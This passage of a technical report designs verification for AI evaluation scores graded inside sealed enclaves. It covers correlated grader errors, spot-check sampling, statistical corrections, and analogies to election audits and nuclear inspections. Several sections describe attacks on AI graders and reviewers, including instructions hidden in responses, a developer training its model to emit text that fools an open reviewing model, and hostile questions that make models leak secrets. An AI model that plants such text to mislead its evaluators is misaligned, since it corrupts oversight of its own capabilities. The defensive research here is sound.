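Studies of multiple-choice questions show that models often share the same misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These results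 suggest that the graders will often be wrong for the same reason, but the percentages do not translate directly into pass and fail verdicts, because two graders that are both wrong about a response always return the same verdict.

Using more accurate models does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more alike among the more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model judged 91–93% of 400 pairs correctly, but their average error correlation was 0.56 (95% range 0.42 to 0.68). They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

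The parties can measure how correlated the graders' errors are by running both graders on the calibration set and counting the transcripts that both misjudge. The usual weakness is that the secret transcripts may differ from the calibration ones. The set also needs to be large, because a grader with a 2% error rate makes only about 8 mistakes on 400 transcripts, too few to estimate reliably how often the other grader makes the same mistakes.

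### Whether rivals would choose less similar graders

Rival parties would probably choose models from different companies, but the evidence on how much this reduces shared errors is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. This reduction is useful, but the 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on another.

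The advantage of using models from different companies may disappear among the most capable models. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models and found an error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation.

They found much less overlap, a correlation of 0.07, between leading models and smaller models with openly available weights. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. At those averages, a small model and a leading model would disagree on about 35% of items, mostly because of the small model's own mistakes. The small model would also repeat about 43% of the leading model's errors, so using it as the second grader would not help the parties much.

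None of these studies tested graders that opposing parties had chosen or trained. Opposing interests should at least help expose manipulation by one side. If the developer's grader wrongly fails 20 correct responses and the evaluator's grader passes them, all 20 appear in the table's cell for responses that only the evaluator's grader passed. Opposing interests don't help when both graders have the same weakness, or when a wrong answer key or a hidden instruction in the response misleads both.

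The developer may also want to avoid a grader from its own model's family. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was greatest for models from the same company. A grader with a reliable key depends less on its own knowledge, but it may still pass the tested model's mistakes when it falls back on that knowledge. In a dangerous-skill test, those false passes would count against the developer.

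### Twins

De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues analyse a similar check in distributed computing, called a twin, alongside sentinels. A twin is an ordinary job that the client sends to two workers. If their results differ, at least one is wrong. The client doesn't have to work out the result beforehand, and a worker acting alone cannot recognise a twin, because it is a genuine job. Twins are roughly twice as effective as sentinels, since each extra job tests two workers. For the same number of extra jobs, duplicating many jobs once works better than sending a few jobs to many workers.

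When two graders judge every secret transcript, the check covers the secret test's exact mix of topics and difficulty. Canaries, which are planted items with known correct grades, can only imitate that mix. The parties also don't need to disguise any planted items as real ones.

Twins work less well when one result is very common, because a lazy worker who always returns it will usually match an honest one. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues calculate that when there are two possible results, sentinels (planted items) become more effective than twins once the more common result accounts for more than 75% of jobs. By that rule, twins would be the better choice at a 58% pass rate and sentinels at 95%.

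If every worker skips every job and returns the most common result, all the twins match, so they don't expose the skipping. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues examined scenarios with 100,000 to more than a trillion jobs and found that adding one to five sentinels was enough to guard against such extreme cases. So few are enough because the workers skip nearly every job. Two graders, however, may share a weakness that makes them both wrong on only 2% of items, and the parties would then need 149 canaries for a 95% chance of exposing it.

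Workers who collude can also defeat twins by comparing their jobs and agreeing on a result. A group that controls half the workers would recognise about a quarter of the twins. The model leaves out correlated errors, which produce matching wrong results without any communication between graders.

De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues suggest making twins harder for colluding workers to recognise by changing one copy in a way that does not affect the result, such as altering an image slightly. The parties could test a single grader in the same way. The enclave would give the grader each response twice, in different layouts, and report how many verdicts changed. If 40 of the 1,000 changed, the grader must have made at least 40 errors across the two runs. The test would miss any response that the grader misjudged both times.

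## Choosing secret items at random for a spot check

The parties can also have a neutral reviewer regrade some of the 1,000 secret items that produced the score. Because the sample comes from the secret items, nobody has to assume that it resembles them. It only has to be drawn at random. If 2% of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, on average 2% of the verdicts in a random sample are wrong, whatever caused the mistakes.

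The reviewer reads the answer keys as well as the responses, so a spot check can reveal a wrong key, which prewritten canaries cannot. It can also reveal an instruction to the grader hidden in a real response. The enclave must keep an encrypted copy of the transcripts for these checks. The calculations below assume that the reviewer's verdicts are correct.

### Fixing the verdicts before the draw

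Anyone who could influence the grading and knew in advance which items the reviewer would open could pass the check by making only those verdicts right. The enclave therefore grades every item and publishes a commitment to each result before anyone draws the sample, as with canaries drawn after grading.

*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes a commitment scheme for election audits that would also work here. For each item, the enclave joins the transcript, the key and the verdict to a long random number, called a salt, and publishes a hash of the result. The commitment is binding, because nobody can find a different transcript, key or verdict that gives the same hash. It is also hiding, because nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. Without the salt, a developer that had guessed a question and its key could rerun its model, hash the transcript with each possible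 verdict and see which hash matched. Benaloh and colleagues recommend a salt of at least 128 bits, which is too long to guess by trial and error.

Before the draw, each side should check that there are exactly 1,000 commitments, all different, because the draw cannot select an item that is missing from the list. The attested program should also confirm that the committed verdicts add up to the released score of 580.

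### A draw that neither side controls

The evaluator may know that some of its answer keys are doubtful and prefer that the reviewer not open them. So that neither side can control which items are drawn, both contribute a random number. Each side publishes a commitment to its number, and they reveal the numbers only after both commitments are public. Otherwise, whoever went second could see the other's number and choose its own to get the sample it wanted.

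The parties then add the two numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by the size of the range. With numbers from 0 to 999, for example, 417 and 838 add up to 1,255, which leaves 255. If the developer picked its number at random, all 1,000 results are equally likely, whatever the evaluator picked. The same is true if the evaluator picked at random, whatever the developer picked, so each side has to trust only its own number. In practice the numbers would be much longer, and a public program would use the result as a seed to generate the list of items. Anyone with the seed can run the program and get the same list.

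The side that reveals its number last can still cheat by working out the sample first and, if it looks unfavourable, claiming a computer failure and asking for a new draw. Benaloh and colleagues specify that the seed be selected only once. The parties can enforce this by agreeing that a side that refuses to reveal its number fails the check. They could also roll ten-sided dice in front of witnesses, another method SOBA allows.

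The enclave then gives the reviewer the selected transcripts, keys and verdicts, together with their salts. The reviewer recomputes each hash and compares it with the published list, so nobody can substitute an edited transcript or a corrected key. If an item is missing, the reviewer should count its verdict as wrong. Otherwise, someone could pass the check by losing items with wrong verdicts. Under a similar rule in SOBA, a missing ballot counts as a vote for the runner-up.

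### How many items the reviewer has to open

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong and the reviewer opens n different items. There are C(1000, n) possible samples, and C(980, n) of them contain no wrong verdict. The chance of missing all 20 is therefore

C(980, n) ÷ C(1000, n) = (1000 − n)/1000 × (999 − n)/999 × … × (981 − n)/981.

Each of the 20 factors is the chance that one more wrong verdict is outside the sample. For the first, that chance is (1000 − n)/1000. If it is outside, 999 − n of the remaining 999 places are also outside, so the second factor is (999 − n)/999, and so on. The product is 5.1% for 137 items and just under 5% for 138, so the reviewer needs to open 138 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict. The spot check needs fewer items than the corresponding 149 canaries because the set is finite, so each correct verdict the reviewer rules out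 leaves the 20 wrong ones among fewer items.

The parties can reduce the number much further by sampling only the failed items. A hidden breach requires at least 20 false fails, all among the 420 failed items, so the reviewer can leave the other 580 unopened. If the reviewer opens n failed items at random, the chance of missing all 20 false fails is C(400, n) ÷ C(420, n), which is 5.03% for 57 items and 4.7% for 58.

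The enclave has to select these 58 items itself, because a published list of failed items would show the evaluator which questions the model got wrong. The attested program can number the failed items in the order of their commitments and use the jointly chosen seed to pick from that list.

The number of items to open depends mainly on how close the score is to the limit of 600.

| Score | Failed items | False fails needed to hide a breach | Failed items to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
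|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 450 | 50 | 25 |
| 580 | 420 | 20 | 58 |
| 590 | 410 | 10 | 105 |
| 595 | 405 | 5 | 182 |
| 599 | 401 | 1 | 381 |

A developer whose model had scored 620 would want the opposite check, for items wrongly marked as passed. The model is within the limit only if at least 21 of its passes are false. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 21 false passes, the reviewer would have to open 82 of the 620 passed items.

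A false fail in the sample does not prove a breach. If the grader made only 5 false fails, a sample of 58 would include at least one of them 53% of the time. The parties could allow one false fail by having the reviewer open 90 failed items instead, as long as they decided this before the draw. But they would learn more by estimating the true number of correct responses. The reviewer would then have to open passed items as well, because false passes make the grader's count too high.

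### Estimating the true number of correct responses

Ameur and colleagues recommend an estimator called augmented inverse-probability weighting, which combines the grader's verdicts on all the items with the reviewer's verdicts on a few. For item i, write

- mᵢ for a prediction, between 0 and 1, of whether the response is correct,
- φᵢ for the chance that the draw selects the item,
- Rᵢ for 1 if the draw selects it and 0 if not, and
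- Yᵢ for the reviewer's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

The estimated number of correct responses is the sum, over all the items, of

mᵢ + (Rᵢ ÷ φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ).

In the simplest version, the prediction is the grader's verdict, so the predictions in the running example add up to 580. Suppose each item has a 10% chance of being drawn, and the reviewer finds three false fails and one false pass. Each mistake stands for ten in the whole set, so the estimate is 580 + 30 − 10, or 600.

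A poor grader does not bias this estimate. Because Rᵢ equals 1 with probability φᵢ, the ratio Rᵢ ÷ φᵢ averages 1 over all possible draws. An item therefore contributes mᵢ + (Yᵢ − mᵢ) = Yᵢ on average, however bad the prediction mᵢ is. This requires independent draws with known probabilities. The prediction for an item also must not use the reviewer's verdict on that item, so Ameur and colleagues divide the items into groups and predict the verdicts in each group from reviews of the other groups.

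A poor grader makes the estimate less precise. If each item has the same chance φ of selection, the standard error is the square root of [(1 − φ) ÷ φ × the sum of the squared prediction errors]. With 40 wrong verdicts and φ at 10%, this is the square root of 9 × 40, or about 19 items, so the 95% range around the estimate of 600 is 563 to 637. If the grader's verdicts were worthless, the best option would be to predict 0.6 for every response, and the margin would be 91 items instead of 37. Even with this useful grader, about 100 reviews are too few to settle such a close result. Reducing the margin to 20 items would take about 280 reviews.

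Ameur and colleagues tested the estimator in the same simulations that showed the weaknesses of calibration and judge panels. With four agents, the Rogan-Gladen correction had a bias of up to 24.5 points, while the audited estimates had a bias of less than 0.3 points and 95% intervals that contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time. In the simulation with 48 types of trajectory, a random audit of 12% kept the average error to about 2 points. In the simulation with three judges, a 10% audit kept the error below 1 point. These errors depend on the number of trajectories as well as the share audited, so a 10% audit of a much smaller test would be less accurate.

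### Opening doubtful items more often

Items can have different chances of being opened. For a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise when each item's chance is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the prediction for that item. This chance is highest when m is 0.5 and falls towards zero as m approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose two graders disagree on 100 of the 1,000 items, and the verdict on each of those is equally likely to be correct or wrong. The graders agree on the other 900, where each verdict has a 2% chance of being wrong. With a budget of about 100 reviews, the rule gives each disputed item a 28% chance of being opened and each of the others an 8% chance. This reduces the margin of error from 38 items to 32. Disputed items are opened more often, so the weights keep this from distorting the result by counting a surprise on a disputed item about 3.5 times and one on any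 other item nearly 13 times.

Every item still needs some chance of being selected. If the parties never opened items on which the graders agreed, they would never find an error in the answer key that had led both graders to the same wrong grade. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum selection probability for all items.

The gain from unequal sampling may be small. In their simulation, a uniform draw had a variance only 7.7% above the best possible. Using a first round of reviews to find doubtful items, then favouring those in a second round, cut the excess to 1.8% with 500,000 trajectories, but it was still 7.6% with 20,000. For a test with 1,000 items, a uniform draw will often be good enough unless the parties already have a clear sign of which items are doubtful, such as disagreement between two graders.

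### Stopping early without weakening the check

The reviewer could open fewer items by starting with a small sample and stopping once the result was clear, but each extra look gives the parties another chance to be misled. Suppose they accept the score if the first 58 failed items contain no false fails. If there is exactly one, they continue to 90 items and accept the score if they find no more. Either sample size used alone has a less than 5% chance of missing a hidden breach, but this combined procedure has a 7.4% chance.

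A running evidence score avoids the problem. The parties use it to compare the possibility that 20 of the 420 fails (4.8%) are false with the possibility that only 1% are. They start the score at 1. After each draw, they multiply it by the probability of the reviewer's finding if 1% of the fails are false, divided by its probability if 4.8% are. A correct fail multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.952, or about 1.04, and a false fail multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.048, or about 0.21. The parties accept the reported score of 580 once the evidence score reaches 20.

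If 20 or more of the fails are false, each draw multiplies the evidence by an average of 1 or less. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, however often the parties check it. If no false fails turn up, the evidence reaches 20 after 78 draws, and if one does, it takes 119. This is more draws than the 58 in a fixed sample, but the parties can continue after finding a mistake without starting again.

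Ameur and colleagues use the same principle to produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid at every look. Their method computes a similar evidence score against each possible value of the true rate. The 95% interval at any point contains the values whose score is still below 20. They simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 trajectories each and calculated an interval after every trajectory. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every look in 53.5% of the streams, while the confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. Its intervals were wider on average at the last look.

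Their guarantee does not cover sampling without replacement from a small benchmark, where each item opened changes the proportion of correct responses among the rest. The parties can avoid this by returning each item to the pool after it is drawn, as Benaloh and colleagues do with ballots. If an item is drawn again, the reviewer's earlier verdict counts a second time. This adds little to the reviewer's reading, since 78 draws from 420 items would include about 71 different items.

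### Corrected judge scores in evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, an open-source Python package that makes this kind of correction by combining a language model's scores with a smaller set of human labels. The package uses prediction-powered inference, which measures the average difference between the human and model scores on the labelled items and uses it to correct the model's average over all items. If the items are drawn uniformly and the verdicts are treated as the predictions, this is essentially the same as the correction from 580 to 600. The package also gives the model's scores less weight when they predict the human ones poorly, and it has a method for keeping that weight stable when there are few labels.

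As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using the model if ρ², the square of the correlation between its scores and the human scores, is at least 0.4, and not using it if ρ² is below 0.2. In the running example, a grader with 20 false fails and 20 false passes would have a ρ² of about 0.84. The package also does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. The method needs at least that many to behave properly, but 15 labels would not make a close score reliable, because with the same grader they would leave a margin of roughly 100 items.

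Arawjo mainly warns against the common practice of reporting that a model agrees well with human graders and then running statistical tests on its uncorrected scores. In his simulations, this produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", and it did not disappear entirely for Cohen's kappa on two-way verdicts. He also shows a case where a real model with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false result. Even if kappa is high, the parties should therefore include the reviewer's verdicts in the estimate rather than accept the score of 580 uncorrected.

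### How election auditors check hidden ballots

The closest working precedent comes from elections, where auditors have to check a count without exposing how individuals voted. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting system's electronic records until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence does not appear, they count every ballot by hand. The audit has a large, preset chance of correcting the result if the reported winner is wrong.

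For the public to trust such an audit, *VAULT* (2019) explains, people must be able to check that the full list of electronic records gives the reported result and that the sampled records match the paper ballots. Publishing every record is the easiest way to allow this, but it makes it possible to buy or coerce votes. One sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, has 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of choices. A vote buyer could demand a particular vote in one contest and an unusual pattern in the others, then look for that pattern in the published list.

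SOBA solves this by publishing the choices in each contest separately, with a commitment in place of the ballot's number. Anyone can add up the votes, but nobody can reassemble a whole ballot unless the draw selects it. VAULT keeps even the separate choices hidden. Officials publish every ballot encrypted in a form that lets anyone combine the encrypted votes into an encrypted total. They prove that this total matches the announced result and decrypt only the ballots in the sample. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) reports that Inyo County, California, audited its November 2020 election this way.

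Verdicts could work like votes in a sealed evaluation, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each side could then check that the hidden verdicts add up to 580 without relying on the enclave to count them. The rule for an inconclusive sample can also apply here, with the parties agreeing in advance whether the reviewer will regrade all the failed items or the score will stand as unconfirmed if the evidence does not reach the required level.

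Elections are usually much larger than AI tests, so a spot check can cover a smaller share of them. With SOBA's suggested settings and a 5% risk limit, a margin of 2% calls for an initial sample of 418 ballots, whether the election has ten thousand ballots or ten million. That is 0.04% of the ballots in an election with a million, while the 138 items in the running example are almost 14% of the test.

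*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) goes further, with a method that never counts some of the votes. It reveals only as many as it needs to establish the winner with the desired confidence, so a coerced voter can claim that the vote they were told to cast is among those still hidden. An evaluation could do the same when the model's score is far from the limit. If a reviewer graded 50 randomly chosen responses and found only 20 correct, that would be strong evidence against a true rate of 60%, and no automatic grader would be needed.

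Election audits also have a paper record independent of the computer. SOBA requires a separate audit of whether officials kept that record safe, because comparing ballots with a corrupted record proves nothing. In a sealed evaluation, the transcript takes the place of the paper ballot, but it comes from the same enclave as the verdict. The spot check therefore still depends on attestation to show that the tested model wrote the response.

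Someone also has to open the commitments. *Peel and Vote* (Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues, 2026) criticises VAULT because the audit stalls if the election authority will not cooperate or attackers have compromised its systems. An enclave can avoid this by releasing the selected items automatically while it is still running. If it has shut down and both sides hold part of the key to the encrypted copy, either side can block the check by withholding its part, so the agreement has to treat a refusal as a failure.

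Encryption should not be a serious obstacle for a test of this size. The system behind the Inyo audit needed about 1,000 processor cores to handle up to a million ballots, and a sealed evaluation has only a thousand verdicts. Paying for the audit can be harder. Inyo County Elections' *Post Election Audits* reports that the county received risk-limiting audits free in 2020 and 2022, but that the $3,000 cost from 2024 is not feasible.

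## What the neutral reviewer sees and reports

Suppose the draw has picked 58 of the 420 failed items and the enclave is ready to open them. The sample sizes worked out so far assume that the reviewer always rules correctly, but reviewers make mistakes that depend partly on what they see and in what order.

### Hiding the grader's verdict

The reviewer needs the question, the full transcript and the answer key or rubric. The reviewer should rule on each response before seeing the grader's verdict, because someone who knows that the grader failed a response may look for reasons to fail it too. The enclave also has to withhold the salt, since a reviewer who had it could work out the verdict from the published hash. Once the reviewer's ruling is recorded, the enclave releases the verdict and the salt, and the reviewer checks them against the published hash.

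If the sample contains only failed items, the reviewer knows how the grader ruled on every one. The enclave can prevent this by mixing in canaries without telling the reviewer which items they are. Canaries with correct responses make "pass" a plausible ruling. If some canaries have wrong responses, the parties can also measure how often the reviewer wrongly passes or wrongly fails a response. Canaries add reading time, but they reveal nothing that the two sides have kept from each other.

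If the answer key is wrong, a reviewer who applies it faithfully will repeat the grader's mistake and uphold a false fail. The reviewer should therefore read the question and response and form a view before opening the key. The report form needs separate rulings on whether the response satisfies the key and whether the key is right.

### The room, the notes and the report

A person can read an item only on a screen outside the enclave, where attestation does not cover what happens to the text. The parties would have to inspect the terminal together, keep it off any network and ban phones and cameras from the room.

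The reviewer also has to write down reasons so that disputes can be settled later. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes a way to keep such notes. A language model in an enclave inspects an organisation's private data and answers an outsider's questions about it. The enclave records the model's reasoning and encrypts the record with the organisation's public key. Both parties get a copy, but only the organisation can open it, for example to defend itself in court. This works because the organisation owns all the data. A reviewer's notes on a sealed evaluation would quote both the evaluator's question and the developer's response, so the two sides should each hold part of the key, and an agreed arbitrator should be able to order them to open the notes.

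The reviewer could report only a yes-or-no result, such as "no false fails found". That is enough to apply a rule agreed in advance, but correcting the score requires a count of the errors. Three false fails among 58 items, for example, would suggest about 22 among all 420, which would put the true number of correct responses at about 602 if there were no false passes. A count by type of error also shows what went wrong, but it can amount to an accusation, because a wrong key is the evaluator's mistake and an instruction hidden in a response comes from the developer's model. The reviewer should never report which items had errors, because the evaluator would then learn which of its questions the model had answered correctly.

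### When the reviewer is wrong

Suppose the grader was right on all 58 items and the reviewer misjudges 3% of items. The chance that the reviewer disagrees with the grader at least once is 1 − 0.97^58, or 83%. If the parties had agreed to reject the score after any disagreement, they would usually reject a correct score. With a 1% error rate, the chance is still 44%. To keep it below 5%, the reviewer could misjudge no more than about one item in 1,100, and few people could be that accurate with open-ended answers.

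Overlooking a false fail does much less harm than a mistaken flag. If 20 of the 420 fails are false, a sample of 58 contains almost three of them on average, so a reviewer who overlooks one may still find another. A reviewer who overlooked one false fail in five would still find at least one 91% of the time, compared with 95% for a perfect reviewer. The parties should therefore concentrate on removing mistaken flags.

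The table compares several rules, for a reviewer who wrongly flags 3% of correct verdicts but notices every false fail.

| Rule for accepting the score | Perfect grader rejected | 20 false fails missed |
|---|---|---|
| 58 items, no flags | 83% | 1% |
| 58 items, up to 4 flags | 3% | 54% |
| 210 items, up to 10 flags | About 5% | About 5% |
| 58 items, no flag that a second, independent reader confirms | 5% | 5% |
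| The same, but the second reader repeats 30% of the first reader's mistakes | 41% | 3% |
| 58 items, no flag left after an adjudicator removes nine in ten mistaken ones | 16% | 4% |

A tolerance on its own works badly with a small sample. The reviewer's mistakes produce about two flags on average and the 20 false fails add fewer than three, so a tolerance high enough to pass an honest grader will often let a breach through. The reviewer would have to check about 210 items, half of all the failed ones, to tell an honest grader from a breach.

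A second reading looks much better, but only if the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, prepared independently at two universities from one specification, went through a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, two human reviewers with the same training may find the same answers confusing. To stop the second reader from deferring to the first, the enclave can mix the flagged items with some that the first reader did not flag.

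Unlike a second reader, the adjudicator sees both rulings and the first reviewer's reasons. The adjudicator can spend an hour on a single item, because a sound grader and a reviewer with a 3% error rate produce only about two flags in 58 items. The enclave should label the rulings A and B so that the adjudicator cannot favour the person or the program. Everything stays sealed except the number of confirmed errors. Some mistaken flags will survive, which is a reason to use the count to correct the score instead of rejecting the score whenever the count is above zero. The parties have to agree on a rule for using the count before the review.

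### A language model as the reviewer

The parties could have a language model review the items inside the enclave, so that nobody has to see them. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using a model as a trusted third party in this way. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the list of permitted outputs. The model keeps no memory of what it has read. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores users' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and can return only "YES" or "NO", and both sides are told if it returns "YES".

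They acknowledge that their guarantees rest on judgments about the model's competence, whereas cryptographic guarantees rest on mathematical assumptions. They tested an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points, asking whether a proposed colouring gave any two connected points the same colour. Its accuracy was only 35%. When it accepted a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. It wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. Current models are much stronger, but the advice to use ordinary code wherever a formula settles the answer still holds.

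Rowstron's experiments test something closer to the judgment a reviewer needs. He took 21 published computer science papers whose code was public, treated the code as secret, and had a recent model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, inspect it. A second agent chose questions for the model, which could answer each one only with true, false, unsure or error. The second agent then combined the answers into a conclusion. When Rowstron gave this agent the wrong paper for each codebase, it correctly concluded every time that the code did not implement the paper.

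Its conclusions on matters of opinion were less stable. Three of the five main questions concerned only the code, such as whether an average programmer would call it production quality or a prototype, so the wrong paper should not have changed the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron describes this as less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. He thinks the changed answers were the borderline ones, but he did not check every answer by hand. He also did not test a sealed system, because he emulated the enclave and sent the code to an outside company's model.

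Unlike a person, a model can review all 420 failed items as easily as 58. But it is then another grader, and it may share the first grader's errors, as leading models often do. If it upholds half of the 20 false fails, the chance of finding at least one false fail in a sample of 58 falls from 95% to 78%. Even if it reads all 420 items, it will find only 10 false fails, and the corrected score will be 590 instead of 600, so the breach will stay hidden.

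A person can share the grader's errors too, but is less likely to obey an instruction in white text or to give credit for a confident tone. A human reviewer can also report that an item is strange in a way the form doesn't cover. One sensible approach is for the model to read every item and for people to read a random sample, including items on which the model and the grader agreed. The human rulings then show how many errors the model and the grader share.

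A reviewing model that can explain its reasons in free text can leak what it has read. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the arrangement that Shumailov and colleagues describe, using three small open models. In one task, a model held a private document and answered other people's questions about it. Without special protection, two of the models disclosed sensitive details in every answer to hostile questions, and the third did so in more than half. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and reword any that leaked. Disclosure in response to hostile questions fell to 3% or less.

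The checking model, Qwen3-8B, came from a different company to avoid bias. But it also judged whether the final answers still leaked information in paraphrase, so it could easily have missed the same leaks both times. A reviewer that can return only "pass" or "fail" avoids paraphrased leaks, and any written reasons can stay encrypted.

### A signed plan and a right of appeal

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows how two sides can set binding limits on what such a model may do. In its setting, an AI company monitors customers' conversations for signs of danger, and the customers fear that the same system could be used for surveillance. The company and the customer both sign a plan, which an open-source model carries out in an enclave. The enclave evaluates only the questions in the plan, and any change needs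 both signatures again. For a spot check, the plan would contain the reviewing model's hash, its prompt, the rule for choosing items and the form of the report. A short piece of ordinary code would block any report that did not match that form, so even a tricked model could not send out a transcript.

Such a plan can also include appeals. When a model wrongly flags something in a company's own data, the company can find the record and show the model's error. It might correct a misspelled name and rerun the check, or propose another question that would clear the record, such as whether a suspicious name is an internal product name. In a sealed evaluation neither side can look up the disputed item, so an appeal has to be more general. The developer might request that the enclave recheck all flagged items with the added question "Does the response make an error that the key does not mention?"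 The other side would have to approve the wording. The plan should also limit the number of appeals and log the failed ones, because a side that could keep rewording the question would eventually get the answer it wanted.

This kind of appeal can correct a misunderstanding but not a lack of ability. If the model doesn't know enough chemistry to see that an unusual method works, a better question may not help, and a human needs to adjudicate the item.

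Both sides can inspect an open model, but Shumailov and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can also search offline for inputs that fool it. The developer could then train its own model to include such text in its responses. To defend against this, the plan could list several models and use the jointly chosen random number to pick one after the transcripts are fixed, so that an attack would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter for hidden instructions that can only raise an alarm. An open-source prototype already runs signed plans in a real enclave, but no opponent has seriously tried to break it yet. Anyone can sign in to its demonstration as either party and read both sides' data, so it is not ready for real secrets.

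### Who appoints the reviewer

A reviewer chosen and paid by one side will struggle to convince the other. The parties could instead each propose a list of qualified people, strike out names they object to, and draw the reviewer at random from the rest. They should split the cost equally, and the fee should not depend on the result. A specialised field may have few qualified people, and many of them will have worked for a developer or an evaluator, so the parties should record these connections before the draw rather than raise them later.

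Suppose the reviewer reports three false fails and the developer alleges bias. The canaries mixed into the review can expose a strong bias, because a reviewer who tends to pass wrong responses will probably have passed some of the canaries with wrong responses too. They could miss a slight bias, since even a reviewer who got all of 30 such canaries right could have a true error rate as high as 10%. A better remedy is for a new reviewer to regrade the same 58 items without seeing the first rulings. This exposes no new items, though one more person sees the existing ones. The agreement should require any objection to the reviewer's background to be raised before the count comes out, and it should say which result stands if the two reviewers differ.

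If nobody seems neutral, each side can appoint its own reviewer. Both reviewers read every selected item, and the enclave sends only the items they disagree on to a third person. If each reviewer independently misjudges 3% of the items, these mistakes will cause about three disagreements among the 58. A partisan reviewer could contest far more, but the number of disagreements would make this obvious, and the third person would still decide. However, each side's reviewer would read the other side's secrets. The developer's reviewer would see genuine test questions and might later help train the next model. An agreement could bar that person from such work for a period, but it would be hard to enforce.

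### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they have to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes work on an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passes. A detector records the gamma rays from a piece of plutonium, and the device calculates the ratio of two forms of the metal, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Because the exact ratio may be secret, the inspector learns only whether it is above an agreed threshold.

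The two countries designed the device together from 2007 so that each could trust it. They used standard electronic parts and wrote two versions of the software, one in a high-level language and one in low-level code, to find out which was easier to verify. In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland. They then improved the analysis and in 2014 tested the device again, against internationally recognised standard samples. These tests gave an idea of how often it might wrongly pass or fail an object in the laboratory, but interpreting a result for an unknown object in a working facility was still difficult. Similarly, error rates on a public calibration set may not apply to secret items. In 2015 the two governments still called the device a research tool and said using it in real inspections would be difficult.

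The United Kingdom and Norway also rehearsed inspections by people. After an exercise in Norway in June 2009 (United Kingdom-Norway Initiative, 2010), they swapped roles in December 2010, and Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site that stood in for a facility in the fictional state of Torland. The hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They provided no building plans, would not explain how the warhead containers were made, and described the building ambiguously. As a result, the inspectors could not judge whether the seals on the containers would be reliable or whether the host could fake a radiation reading. They also left unsure how what they had seen related to dismantling a warhead.

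A reviewer of test items could end up in the same position. If the reviewer sees a response without the model's intermediate steps, or a rubric full of undefined terms, they might follow every rule and still be unable to say whether the verdict was right. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties need to agree on definitions and procedures before the visit, and that access rules must cover equipment as well as people. For a spot check, the parties could rehearse the whole review on public items, so that the reviewer can ask for missing information while the parties can still change the form.

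Good procedures may not be enough to keep both sides' confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the United States and the United Kingdom's own exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish this confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust in the other side's motives, and argue that verification has to work even with little trust. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants in a later exercise, held by a larger group of countries, saw information barriers and inspection procedures as a path forward, although tough challenges remained.

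### Whether the reviewer is already a leak

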